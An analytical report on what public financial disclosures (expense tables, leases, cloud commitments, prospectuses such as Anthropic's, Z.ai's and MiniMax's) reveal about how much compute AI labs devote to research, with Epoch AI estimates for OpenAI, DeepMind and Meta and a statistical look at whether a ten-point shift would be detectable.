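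This standard has no fixed list of categories, so it could in principle reveal how much a lab spends on research compute. If the lab's chief executive regularly receives a profit report that lists research compute as a separate cost, the lab should publish that cost when it is significant. If the report shows only total research expense, the lab can publish only that. The public therefore sees roughly the breakdown that management chose for its own use, so a company that wants to reveal less has some reason to keep its regular reports simple.

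### Renting chips and owning them

Compute has no row of its own in the new expense table. Where it appears depends on how the lab gets its chips:

| Source of the chips | Where research compute appears |
|---|---|
| Cloud service contract | Other items |
| Operating lease (similar to ordinary renting) | Usually other items |
| Finance lease (similar to buying on credit) | Depreciation or amortisation |
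| Ownership | Depreciation, with electricity in other items |

A company's operating lease cost can get a separate row only if all of it falls in one expense line. A lab that leases chips for both research and serving customers would not qualify. Neither would a lab that uses all its leased chips for research but also leases an office for its sales staff, unless the office's cost was immaterial.

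If the invented lab rents all its chips through cloud contracts, its table will divide the $8 billion of research expense into $2 billion of employee compensation and $6 billion of other items. A reader can calculate that pay is 25% of the total and compute is at most 75%. Compute is exactly 75% for the invented lab because it buys nothing else for research, but real labs also pay for data and contractors. If those took up $2 billion of the $6 billion, compute would be 50% of the total and the table would show the same numbers.

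A reader can estimate the compute share more accurately if the lab owns its chips, because most of the cost then appears as depreciation. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spreading the construction cost over six to ten years gives $3.8 billion to $6.3 billion of depreciation a year, which is 80% to 90% of the total annual cost. The invented lab's table might then show $2 billion of pay, $5 billion of depreciation and $1 billion of other items. Ignoring the small amount of depreciation on things like office furniture, the compute share would be between about 63% and 75%, depending on how much of the other items was compute.

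OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs that outsiders most want to follow, mainly rent their compute. Epoch AI says that cloud partners own virtually all of it. If either lab began buying its own chips, its depreciation would jump and other items would fall, even if its research didn't change. Pay as a fraction of research expense would be less affected, so it is probably the best figure to take from the new table. But it doesn't separate spending on agents from spending on training runs, because both are part of the non-pay remainder.

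### What Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed

Two much smaller labs have already published better figures. Z.ai and MiniMax, both Chinese, sold shares to the public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI took these amounts, in millions of US dollars, from their prospectuses:

| | Z.ai, first half of 2025 | MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 27 | 53 |
| Research compute | 183 | 142 |
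| Compute for customers | 9 | 38 |
| Staff | 72 | 48 |
| Other costs | 48 | 86 |
| Total expenses | 312 | 314 |

Research compute was 59% of total expenses at Z.ai and 45% at MiniMax. Those totals include sales, administration and serving customers. Excluding the compute used to serve customers, research compute was 60% of expenses at Z.ai and 51% at MiniMax. Compute's share of research spending must be higher than this, because the remaining expenses include some staff and other costs outside research.

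One period's figures from each company can't show whether Z.ai had automated more of its research than MiniMax. Z.ai may instead have paid more for its chips, trained larger models or employed fewer people for each experiment. Similar figures over several periods, alongside staff costs, would be much more useful for separating these explanations.

Accounting standards explain only some of this detail. International rules require companies that group their costs by purpose to also disclose employee costs, and Epoch AI found the staff figures in the appendices that contain the accounts. It found the compute figures in the main text of the prospectuses. Companies probably included these more because of Hong Kong's listing rules, which require a prospectus to give investors enough information to make an informed assessment of the particular business. A company that spends half its money on research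 compute would find it hard to justify omitting the amount.

Hong Kong also has a special listing route for technology companies, Chapter 18C of its rules. Applicants must show that research makes up a minimum share of their operating spending, from 15% for companies with substantial revenue to 50% for some with little or none. That gives them a reason to document research costs carefully, but the rule does not require them to report compute separately. The compute detail in prospectuses therefore seems to come from a broad duty to inform investors and from the exchange's review of the prospectus. Neither guarantees that a company will publish the same breakdown every year after it lists.

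### Alphabet-level activities

The closest public figure for Google DeepMind's research spending is the cost of what Alphabet calls Alphabet-level activities, which it reports outside its segments. This cost was $9.2 billion in 2023, $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $5.4 billion, or about $22 billion at an annual rate, according to Epoch AI.

Alphabet says these costs mainly reflect shared AI research and development, but they also include philanthropy, some finance, personnel and legal costs, and certain fines and settlements. In 2023 they also included the cost of layoffs and giving up office space. These one-off charges make 2023 a poor starting point because they hide some of the later growth in AI spending. The figure may also leave out DeepMind research closely tied to a particular product.

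Philanthropy and personnel costs are unlikely to explain a rise as large as the 60% in 2025. Epoch AI thinks AI research accounted for perhaps $15 billion to $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and uses the figure as weak evidence in its estimate of DeepMind's compute. So Alphabet was probably spending much more on AI research, but hiring, larger training runs and wider use of agents could all have contributed to the increase.

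Starting with the 2027 annual report, the new expense table will show how much of Alphabet's total research expense went to pay and how much to depreciation. It won't show that split for Alphabet's shared AI research, because the table covers only lines on the face of the income statement, and Alphabet-level activities, which includes that research, is not one of them.

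## Capital spending, leases and cloud commitments

Research expense covers chips that a lab has already used. The lab has to secure them in advance, often by more than a year, so its purchases and contracts could give an earlier warning. How much outsiders can see depends on whether the lab buys the chips, leases them or pays for a cloud service.

### Buying, leasing and promising to pay

Capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, appears in the accounts of the company that owns the assets, which may not be the company that uses them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic's capex in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. That is about 5% of what the company spent on compute. SpaceX put $7.72 billion into AI infrastructure in the first quarter alone, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*, and it now rents a large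 block of its chips to Anthropic. An outsider could therefore learn very little about which company does more AI research by comparing their capex.

A lab leases chips, in the accounting sense, if it controls what particular machines do and the owner can't freely swap them for others. The lease is a finance lease if it closely resembles a purchase, for example because it covers most of the chips' useful life. Otherwise it is an operating lease. Under US rules, the lab records an asset and a matching liability on its balance sheet for both kinds, but only once the chips become available. It can leave leases of a year or less off the balance sheet.

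Most cloud contracts are service contracts, so the lab never records the chips as its own. Until the seller delivers, the lab has only a purchase commitment, a contract to buy goods or services in the future. The seller counts its side of the contract in its remaining performance obligations, the contracted revenue it has not yet earned, which investors usually call backlog.

### One contract in two sets of accounts

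Suppose the invented lab signs a contract with a cloud company on 1 October 2026. The cloud company will spend $8 billion on a data centre during 2027 and supply capacity from January 2028 to December 2031. The lab will pay $3 billion a year, or $12 billion in all, whether or not it uses the capacity.

| Period | The lab's accounts | The cloud company's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, October 2026 | A $12 billion commitment, described outside the main statements | $12 billion of remaining performance obligations |
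| Construction, 2027 | No change | $8 billion of capex |
| Use, 2028 to 2031 | $3 billion of expense a year | $3 billion of revenue and $2 billion of depreciation a year |

The deal would first appear in the lab's own public reports in its annual report for 2026. If the lab is a new filer like Anthropic, that report is due at the end of March 2027, nine months before the chips start running. The deal wouldn't affect the income statement until the first quarter of 2028, and it would never affect the lab's capex. Until 2028, the accounts would look the same whether research takes up 60% of the chips' time or 10%. Research expense would then rise by $1.8 billion a year in the first case and $0.3 billion in the second.

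If the contract instead gives the lab control of specific machines, it counts as a lease. Nothing goes on the balance sheet during construction. When the chips become available, the lab records a liability equal to the present value of its payments, about $10.4 billion at an interest rate of 6%. Under an operating lease, it still reports $3 billion of expense a year. Under a finance lease, it reports $2.6 billion a year of depreciation and puts the rest under interest, below operating profit, so its research expense would be 13% lower than under an operating lease for the same chips at the same price.

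The contract could also barely appear in either company's disclosures. If the lab can leave without penalty on 90 days' notice, its firm commitment is only about $0.75 billion at any time, and the seller counts only the non-cancellable period. The seller may leave out even that, because the rules exempt contracts of a year or less. If the lab pays only for what it uses, neither company has a fixed amount to report.

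### The table that the SEC removed

After Enron hid large debts in separate companies, the SEC required most listed companies to publish a table of contractual obligations in their annual reports. From 2003 the table listed long-term debt, leases, purchase obligations and other long-term liabilities, and grouped the payments by when they were due: within one year, in one to three years, in three to five years, or later. In November 2020 the SEC voted to drop the requirement, and companies could leave the table out from 2021.

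The SEC's main reason was that the table repeated information in the notes to the accounts. That was true of debt and leases, but much less so of purchase obligations, the row where a cloud contract would appear.

Management must now discuss material cash requirements from known contracts for the next 12 months and beyond. It must name the type of obligation and the period, but it can choose the layout and combine suppliers. The notes must still give lease payments for each of the next five years and describe signed leases that have not started if they create significant obligations.

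The notes must also include a five-year schedule of some purchase commitments. It covers commitments that the company can't realistically cancel, that have more than a year to run, and that the company negotiated as part of arranging finance for the supplier's facilities. The company doesn't have to investigate whether the supplier borrowed against the contract. A lab could therefore leave an ordinary contract with a cash-rich cloud company out of this schedule. If the contract were large, the lab would still have to cover it in management's discussion, though perhaps only as part of a total.

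### What Anthropic has promised to spend

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026. Its signed leases that had not yet started rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. Agreements after June added about $245 billion.

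The October prospectus left the total blank, so readers calculated their own. Downing and Mowshowitz put it at roughly $800 billion. Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) included $125 billion to $150 billion of future capacity on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic leaves that amount out of its own table because it is only an estimate.

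Some of these totals mix different kinds of commitment. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reported at least $389.9 billion pledged to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. That equals the minimum payments to the three cloud companies plus the maximum payment to SpaceX.

On 2 November, Anthropic put its compute commitments at $895.4 billion, a figure it had previously left blank. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). The table below lists the largest contracts. The terms for the three cloud companies come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The Broadcom figure comes from an earlier draft prospectus described in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold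 revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), and the SpaceX maximum comes from Forlini.

| Partner | Amount | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon commits a material breach and fails to fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for a breach, or for capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |
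| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in early 2027 |

The total combines cloud services, chip leases, buildings and power. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), it includes leases on facilities that are not yet operating, so it is neither a debt due now nor an expense. Some power and data centre contracts last 20 years, compared with five for the chip leases, and also require Anthropic to pay whatever fuel costs. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and about half is due after 2030. Most of the total is therefore irrelevant to someone watching for automated research in the next two years.

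According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on unmet conditions or can be cancelled. For example, $34.9 billion of a commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda can't secure a lease on its facility. Excluding the $213.8 billion leaves $681.6 billion, or 76% of the total.

It isn't clear how much of the SpaceX contracts is in either number. The contracts cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and Anthropic could exit both by the end of May 2027. They don't seem to be in the conditional group, because only $4.3 billion of that group falls in the year to September 2027. They add roughly $20 billion to the total if Anthropic counted its payments to SpaceX only until it can leave, or $120.5 billion if it counted the maximum.

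These totals are also hard to compare over time. The draft that Almazora described had commitments of $518 billion, about 80% of them payable regardless of use. The November figure, five weeks later, is 73% higher, but the minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which appear in both documents, rose by only 9%, from $252.5 billion to $276.2 billion. Much of the remaining increase could come from a change in what Anthropic counted.

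### Reading a lab through its suppliers

Outsiders knew about many of these contracts before Anthropic published anything. Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that 999 SEC filings named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, and that Anthropic wrote none of them. Most came from investment funds that held its shares, but some came from companies that sold it compute.

The most informative disclosure was SpaceX's prospectus, published on 20 May 2026. It said that Anthropic "has agreed to pay us $1.25 billion per month through May 2029" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) calculated the full value. Anthropic's own prospectus came five months later. A reader who looked only at backlogs might have missed the deal, because the notice period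 could keep most of that $45 billion out of SpaceX's remaining performance obligations.

SpaceX's later accounts also help check Anthropic's. In the third quarter, an unnamed "Customer B" paid SpaceX $5.028 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. In the same quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute from suppliers it didn't name. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match but doesn't treat it as proof.

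Large suppliers' disclosures are less useful than those of small ones, because a contract that barely affects Google's results can be a small landlord's most important event of the year. Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September. Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum commitment makes up 19% of it, but he could do so only because Anthropic had published the minimum. Google's backlog is similarly hard to break down by customer. By contrast, TeraWulf, a much smaller data centre company, filed a report in July on its 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts to Anthropic in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028.

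Size alone doesn't determine which contracts companies describe in their filings, though. CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, issued a press release about a deal with Anthropic reportedly worth $6.8 billion, but didn't mention Anthropic in any of its SEC filings that year. Companies have some freedom in deciding which contracts to describe, and regulators sometimes question their choices. SEC staff, for example, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreement itself as a material contract.

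Suppliers' filings matter more for OpenAI, which publishes no accounts of its own. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, the chip maker Nvidia wrote that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia gave no amount, and Epoch AI couldn't tell whether it was above 10% of revenue, a common threshold for such disclosures. The remark only confirms the common view that OpenAI used a great deal of compute.

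Analysts can convert some of these amounts into numbers of chips. They still need to know how many of those chips do research.

### Debt in separate companies

The chips that Anthropic leases have to be bought before it starts paying rent on them. In one large deal, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged for a special-purpose vehicle, a company created for a single transaction, to borrow about $36 billion, buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes three layers of debt, of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion. The structure is reportedly meant to keep the debt off the balance sheet. Broadcom, which helps to make the TPUs, backs most of the loan. Its filing described the beneficiary only as "a customer," although its press release named Anthropic.

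Anthropic would have to include the vehicle's debt in its own accounts if it both directed the vehicle's most important activities and stood to bear significant losses or receive significant gains from it. Otherwise the debt stays off Anthropic's balance sheet, but Anthropic must still record its own lease liability once the chips are running, and that liability may be nearly as large as the loan. Until then, the obligation appears only among its commitments. If a cloud company instead borrowed to buy the same chips and sold their use as a service, the obligation would never appear on Anthropic's balance sheet.

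The 2020 rule also ended the requirement that companies discuss off-balance-sheet arrangements in a separate section of the annual report. Companies now cover them in the general discussion of their finances.

Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, about $35 billion of it for TPU systems with a capacity of more than a gigawatt and the rest for five data centres. Forkast puts chip leases alone at $71 billion, a figure that may include a second deal of about $36 billion. Much of the debt Epoch AI found dates from early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. A reader who followed the lenders could therefore have seen a large expansion coming well before it appeared in Anthropic's accounts. Filings by Broadcom, Google, Apollo and the insurer Athene each contained some of the relevant information.

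### Commitments as an early warning

Commitments are worth watching partly because of their timing. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, according to Global Data Center Hub, so an outsider would still have six to 12 months' notice even with a six-month reporting delay.

Commitments also limit how much research a lab can do. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute in the first half of 2026 served customers. If the rest went to research, turning away every customer would have increased Anthropic's research compute by less than half. A larger increase would have required new chips, and so new contracts.

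But the limit is loose, because labs can also get compute at short notice. About half of Anthropic's $9.9 billion compute bill in the third quarter was for short-term contracts, and the SpaceX deal went from signing to first use within about a month. The limit also applies to total research compute, so the share that agents direct could rise from a tenth to nine tenths without any new contract.

A more basic problem is that companies can use the same chips to serve customers or do research. Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. It has since added AMD's chips, and Forlini reports that the company spent years building software to move work among all four. An outsider who knows that Anthropic has rented a billion dollars' worth of any of these chips still knows almost nothing about how the company will use them.

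SpaceX's first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, is a good example of how a cluster can switch from training models to serving customers. SpaceX had trained its own models there, but moved that work to a newer site when it rented the building and its more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly to serve its subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

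Knowing the purpose of one contract tells us little about how much compute a lab uses for research, because the lab can reassign the data halls it already has. Suppose a lab uses 60 halls for customers and 40 for research. It rents 50 more, truthfully announces that they are all for customers, and moves 50 of the old halls to research. Its research compute has more than doubled, from 40 halls to 90, although the only new contract is for serving customers.

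The wording of contracts gives little indication of whether a lab will use the compute it buys for research or for customers. SpaceX's prospectus describes what Anthropic is buying only as "access to compute capacity," and the other published terms cover price, duration and cancellation. On the website of GIC, a Singaporean state fund that invests in Anthropic, Anthropic describes Amazon's cloud as its "primary cloud provider and training partner," but this doesn't stop it from using Amazon's chips for customers. One exception is the compute that runs Claude inside products that cloud companies sell themselves. Epoch AI notes that a lab may be unable to move this compute to research, and estimates that it made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total in 2025.

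The type of chip could be more informative, because some designs are good at running models but poor at training them. A lab that ordered huge numbers of these would probably not be planning a bigger training run. But research agents also need chips that run models, so an outsider could not tell from the order alone whether the lab expected a surge in automated research or in customers.

A giant campus is also some evidence of plans for training. The largest training runs need many chips on very fast connections, usually in one place, while a lab can spread the work of serving customers over many smaller sites. But those plans can change quickly, as they did at Colossus 1, and small experiments and agents can run at either kind of site. Anthropic also now reserves buildings first and chips later, when its needs are "more certain," so it may sign early contracts before deciding how to use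 the space.

The most promising approach is to compare the growth of compute capacity with the growth of sales. If a lab commits to far more compute than its customers could use, it probably wants the rest for research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's purchase commitments grew about fivefold and its commitments for leases yet to start grew about sixfold. But sales grew almost as fast, from an annual rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $46 billion by the second quarter of 2026, so there was no obvious surplus.

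Capacity is meant to serve future customers, so the comparison needs a sales forecast. Cape Fear Advisors forecasts revenue of $81.7 billion for the year to September 2027 if growth slows sharply, and $193.6 billion if revenue keeps rising by 47% a quarter. The $69.8 billion of commitments due that year would be 85% of revenue in the first case and 36% in the second, compared with compute costs of 58% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The same contracts could therefore leave a large surplus for research in the first case or a severe shortage in the second.

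Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between the forecasts. Anthropic's customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases by June, according to Kahn, and many of them can leave at any time. Anthropic is also uncertain about its future sales, because it must arrange capacity years before it knows the revenue, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said it plans around a pessimistic scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills. If sales exceed that scenario, customers will want more compute than Anthropic planned for, and Anthropic will have to divide what it has between them and its research.

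## Estimating how compute is split between customers and research

Outsiders can learn from contracts roughly how much compute a lab will have, but not how the lab will split it between customers and research. Analysts have tried to estimate the split from reported costs, power capacity and chip purchases.

### Subtracting what users cost

The simplest method starts with a lab's total compute bill and removes whatever served users:

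**Research compute = total compute cost − compute in cost of revenue − compute for free users recorded elsewhere**

Subtracting $3 billion for paying customers and $1 billion for free users from the invented lab's $10 billion total leaves $6 billion, or 60%. Real labs rarely publish all three inputs.

Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's split for 2025 using figures from The Information, a technology news site. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models and expected a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. That margin implies that the cost of revenue was $2.7 billion, which Epoch AI takes to be the cost of running models for customers. Training and running the models therefore cost $6.8 billion in total, of which research accounted for 60%.

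Anthropic's later accounts support the total. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the bill for the first nine months of 2025 at $4.4 billion, which would leave $2.4 billion for the fourth quarter. That is plausible because it falls between the average of about $1.5 billion a quarter until then and the bill of about $3.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

The split is much less certain than the total. If $0.5 billion of the $4.1 billion served free users, research compute was $3.6 billion and its share was 53%. The estimated research share could just as easily be too low, because cost of revenue can include things other than compute. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic paid cloud companies $360 million in 2025 as their share of revenue from selling Claude. If the $2.7 billion included that payment, customers used only $2.34 billion of compute, and subtracting that from the total gives a research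 share of 66%. These two modest classification errors produce a 13-point range, even with the total fixed.

Subtraction also counts as research any compute the analyst fails to assign to users, including idle chips and the compute used when the lab's own lawyers and sales staff run its models. A lab that rented capacity well ahead of demand would seem to have shifted compute toward research until customer demand caught up.

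OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 don't show exactly how its compute was split either. Epoch AI uses a reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion. Subtracting the $7.5 billion cost of revenue leaves $8.8 billion for research, or 54% of the bill, before any adjustment for free users. OpenAI seems to record free users' compute under marketing, and each $1 billion of that compute lowers the research share by six percentage points. If free users accounted for $3 billion of the $5.73 billion marketing expense, the research share would be 36%.

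OpenAI's research payments to Microsoft, which TechSpot reported as $10.59 billion, are 65% of its reported cloud bill. Adding the cost of revenue gives $18.1 billion, more than the whole bill, so either those two figures include costs other than compute or the reported bill leaves some compute out. Even someone with OpenAI's audited accounts could defend any research share from about 36% to 65%.

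### Counting OpenAI's chips

Epoch AI's September 2026 method estimates a lab's total compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, measured in theoretical 8-bit operations per second. OpenAI is the easiest lab to measure because it is the only one to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025.

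Epoch AI converts the last figure into chips as follows:

1. It starts with 1,900 megawatts and allows for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way.
2. It assumes a 90% chance that the figure covers only computing equipment. Otherwise the figure also covers cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI divides it by between 1.1 and 1.7.
3. It allows for mistakes in OpenAI's own number, which gives 1,950 megawatts of computing equipment.
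4. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix as Nvidia's sales, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
5. It divides the power among those chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, and the newer GB200 needs about 2,090.
6. It converts the chips to H100-equivalents, counting each GB200 as 2.53.

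The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI thinks there is a 90% chance that the true value is between 1.25 million and 2.19 million. The estimate depends heavily on the mix of chips, since the same 1,950 megawatts would power 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.4 million if every chip were a GB200.

Epoch AI's second method uses OpenAI's reported cloud spending, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Because spending grew during 2025, the annual total understates OpenAI's rate of spending by December, which was about $24 billion a year if growth was steady. At an illustrative price of $1.70 an hour each, that would rent about 1.64 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI allows for different prices and patterns of growth and reaches the same central estimate, with an interval of 1.14 million to 2.41 million.

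The agreement between the two methods is good evidence about OpenAI's total compute, but it gives no evidence about how OpenAI splits that compute between research and customers, because labs use the same chips for both.

### From total compute to a research share

Epoch AI again uses reports of OpenAI's spending to estimate the split. It puts OpenAI's research compute in 2025 at $8 billion, half of the company's compute bill, and converts that share to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion assumes that chips used for research cost about the same as chips used to serve customers. It also applies the split for the whole year to the chips that OpenAI had at the end of the year.

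The research share also depends on whose compute is counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on chips that OpenAI probably leaves out of its totals. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that including them might raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, which would lower its research share from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the compute that cloud companies use to run Claude, so the total behind its 60% research share already includes that compute. Anthropic's research share in 2025 was therefore 10 points higher than OpenAI's using each lab's own definition, and about 20 points higher using Anthropic's definition for both.

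The research share of compute spending can be a misleading measure of research, as OpenAI's 2024 figures show. Press reports collected by Epoch AI put OpenAI's spending that year at $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research compute and $1.8 billion for inference, so research and training made up 69% of the total. Epoch AI's newer documentation puts the 2024 cloud bill at $6.8 billion. If the additional $1 billion went to serving users, the share was 59%, even though spending on research and training was the same.

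On either figure, the research share of OpenAI's compute fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points in 2025 because customers' use grew faster than research use. Research compute still doubled in dollars and probably more than tripled in H100-equivalents. An observer watching only for a rise in the research share would have missed this expansion.

### DeepMind's share of Google's chips

Google DeepMind has no compute bill of its own to subtract from. Epoch AI instead starts with all of Google's chips and estimates how many DeepMind uses:

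| Step | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs, in H100-equivalents | 4.98 million | 4.25 to 5.85 million |
| Share installed and running | 69% | 55% to 88% |
| Chips running | 3.42 million | 2.62 to 4.55 million |
| Share of compute serving Google Cloud | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| DeepMind's share of the cloud half | 35% | 20% to 61% |
| DeepMind's share of the other half | 57% | 40% to 81% |
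| DeepMind's share of all running chips | 46% | 32% to 67% |
| DeepMind's compute | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |

The 46% is half of 35% plus half of 57%. DeepMind has a share of the cloud half because Google Cloud sells access to Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models.

The 50% comes from Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's finance chief. Asked about capital spending on the February 2026 earnings call, Ashkenazi said that "just over half of our ML [machine learning] compute" would go to the cloud business that year (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Transcript*). According to Epoch AI, Ashkenazi had described the 2025 split as around half. At a Morgan Stanley conference in March, Ashkenazi again put the share at "approximately half or just over half" (Alphabet, 2026).

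Ashkenazi's statement is unusually direct for a company of Alphabet's size, but she didn't say whether the split was in dollars, power or computing capacity. Google Cloud also rents chips to Anthropic, so some of the cloud half, which Alphabet counts as serving customers, is used for Anthropic's AI research.

Epoch AI had to estimate DeepMind's share of each half largely by judgement. For the cloud half, it reasoned that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, so Gemini probably used less than half of the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents there. For the other half, it relied partly on Alphabet's spending on shared AI research, which suggests very roughly 1 million H100-equivalents for DeepMind's research. The main argument for a lower share is that search, advertising, maps and self-driving cars also need chips.

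Outside estimates of the split are hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, attributed about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind training. If half went to Google Cloud, only 10% would remain for every other internal use, including Gemini's consumer app and Search. Epoch AI notes the conflict and gives the 40% figure limited weight.

DeepMind's estimated 46% share of Google's running chips includes those that run Gemini for users, so even an accurate estimate would overstate research's share. If research used 1 million of DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents, it took 63% of DeepMind's compute and 29% of Google's running chips. Either percentage could serve as a signal, but they can move in opposite directions. Rapid growth in Gemini's use would lower research's share of DeepMind's compute, while its share of Google's chips could rise if Google gave DeepMind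 chips previously used for Search.

### Meta and Microsoft

Epoch AI's estimate for Meta is similar in form but rests on weaker evidence. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which about 1.7 million were running. Its AI lab, Meta Superintelligence Labs, shares them with the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52%, with an interval of 33% to 81%, and calls this range "vibe-sy".

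In early 2025, Meta said it expected most of that year's capital spending to go to its "core business" rather than to generative AI. But the core business includes spending that has nothing to do with AI. In one of Epoch AI's examples, 51% of capital spending goes to the core business and 70% goes to AI. The 30% not spent on AI all belongs to the core business, so AI for posts and advertisements could be as little as 21% of the total. Generative AI would then get 49% of capital spending but 70% of AI spending.

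Mark Zuckerberg's promise to give Meta's lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher" is even less useful for estimating the split, because Meta didn't say who counts as a researcher or whether the compute includes large training runs.

Ashkenazi's simpler statement seems to have made Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's compute considerably more precise. For 2024, when Google had published no such split, the interval was 25% to 76%. For 2025 it was 32% to 67%, about a third narrower. Part of the difference is that earlier years are harder to estimate, but a single figure from an executive was probably more informative than most of the indirect evidence.

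Microsoft also builds its own models while selling compute to others, so a similar figure from its executives would be valuable. Epoch AI has no estimate for Microsoft. It says it knows little about how much frontier AI work Microsoft and Amazon do internally, and that either could be doing a lot.

### Whether a ten-point shift would stand out

Suppose a lab increases research from 50% to 60% of its compute, and an analyst estimates the share before and after the shift. DeepMind's interval of 32% to 67% is a reasonable guide to how accurate such estimates are, although it is for a slightly different share.

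If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval 35 points wide implies a standard deviation, or typical error, of 10.6 points. The change between two estimates includes the errors in both, so if those errors are independent, the typical error in the change is 10.6 × √2, or 15 points, which is larger than the shift.

With DeepMind's interval, an analyst who wants to raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time should report a shift only when the estimated share rises by at least 25 points. A real ten-point shift would pass that threshold 16% of the time. Meta's interval is wider, so the threshold would be higher, and a ten-point shift would pass it only 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of being detected, a real shift would have to be about 37 points with DeepMind's interval and 51 points with Meta's.

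An observer would learn very little if such a test raised no alarm. Someone who initially gave a ten-point shift a 50% chance should lower that estimate only to 47% in that case. An alarm should raise it to 77%, but alarms would be rare.

A ten-point shift that the estimates miss may not change the amount of research a lab does by much. Raising research's share of compute from 50% to 60% gives the lab 20% more research compute. At the fourfold annual growth that Josh You found in Anthropic's compute spending, a lab would get the same increase in about seven weeks without changing its split. The shift would matter more as a sign that the lab now expects a higher return from research.

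### When a change is easier to estimate than a level

The calculation above treats the two errors as independent, which is often too pessimistic. An analyst who misunderstands a company's accounts one year will probably misunderstand them the same way the next. The two estimates are then wrong by similar amounts, so much of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

The correlation between the errors measures how much of this happens. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If the typical error in each estimate is still 10.6 points, the results are:

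| Correlation | Typical error in the change | Chance of detecting a ten-point shift | Shift with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0 points | 16% | 37 points |
| 0.5 | 10.6 points | 24% | 26 points |
| 0.9 | 4.8 points | 68% | 12 points |
| 0.95 | 3.4 points | 91% | 8 points |

The test is useful only if the errors are very similar. Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the errors in Anthropic's reported cloud bills for 2024 and 2025. If the errors in estimates of the research share were no more strongly correlated than that, an analyst would miss three out of four ten-point shifts.

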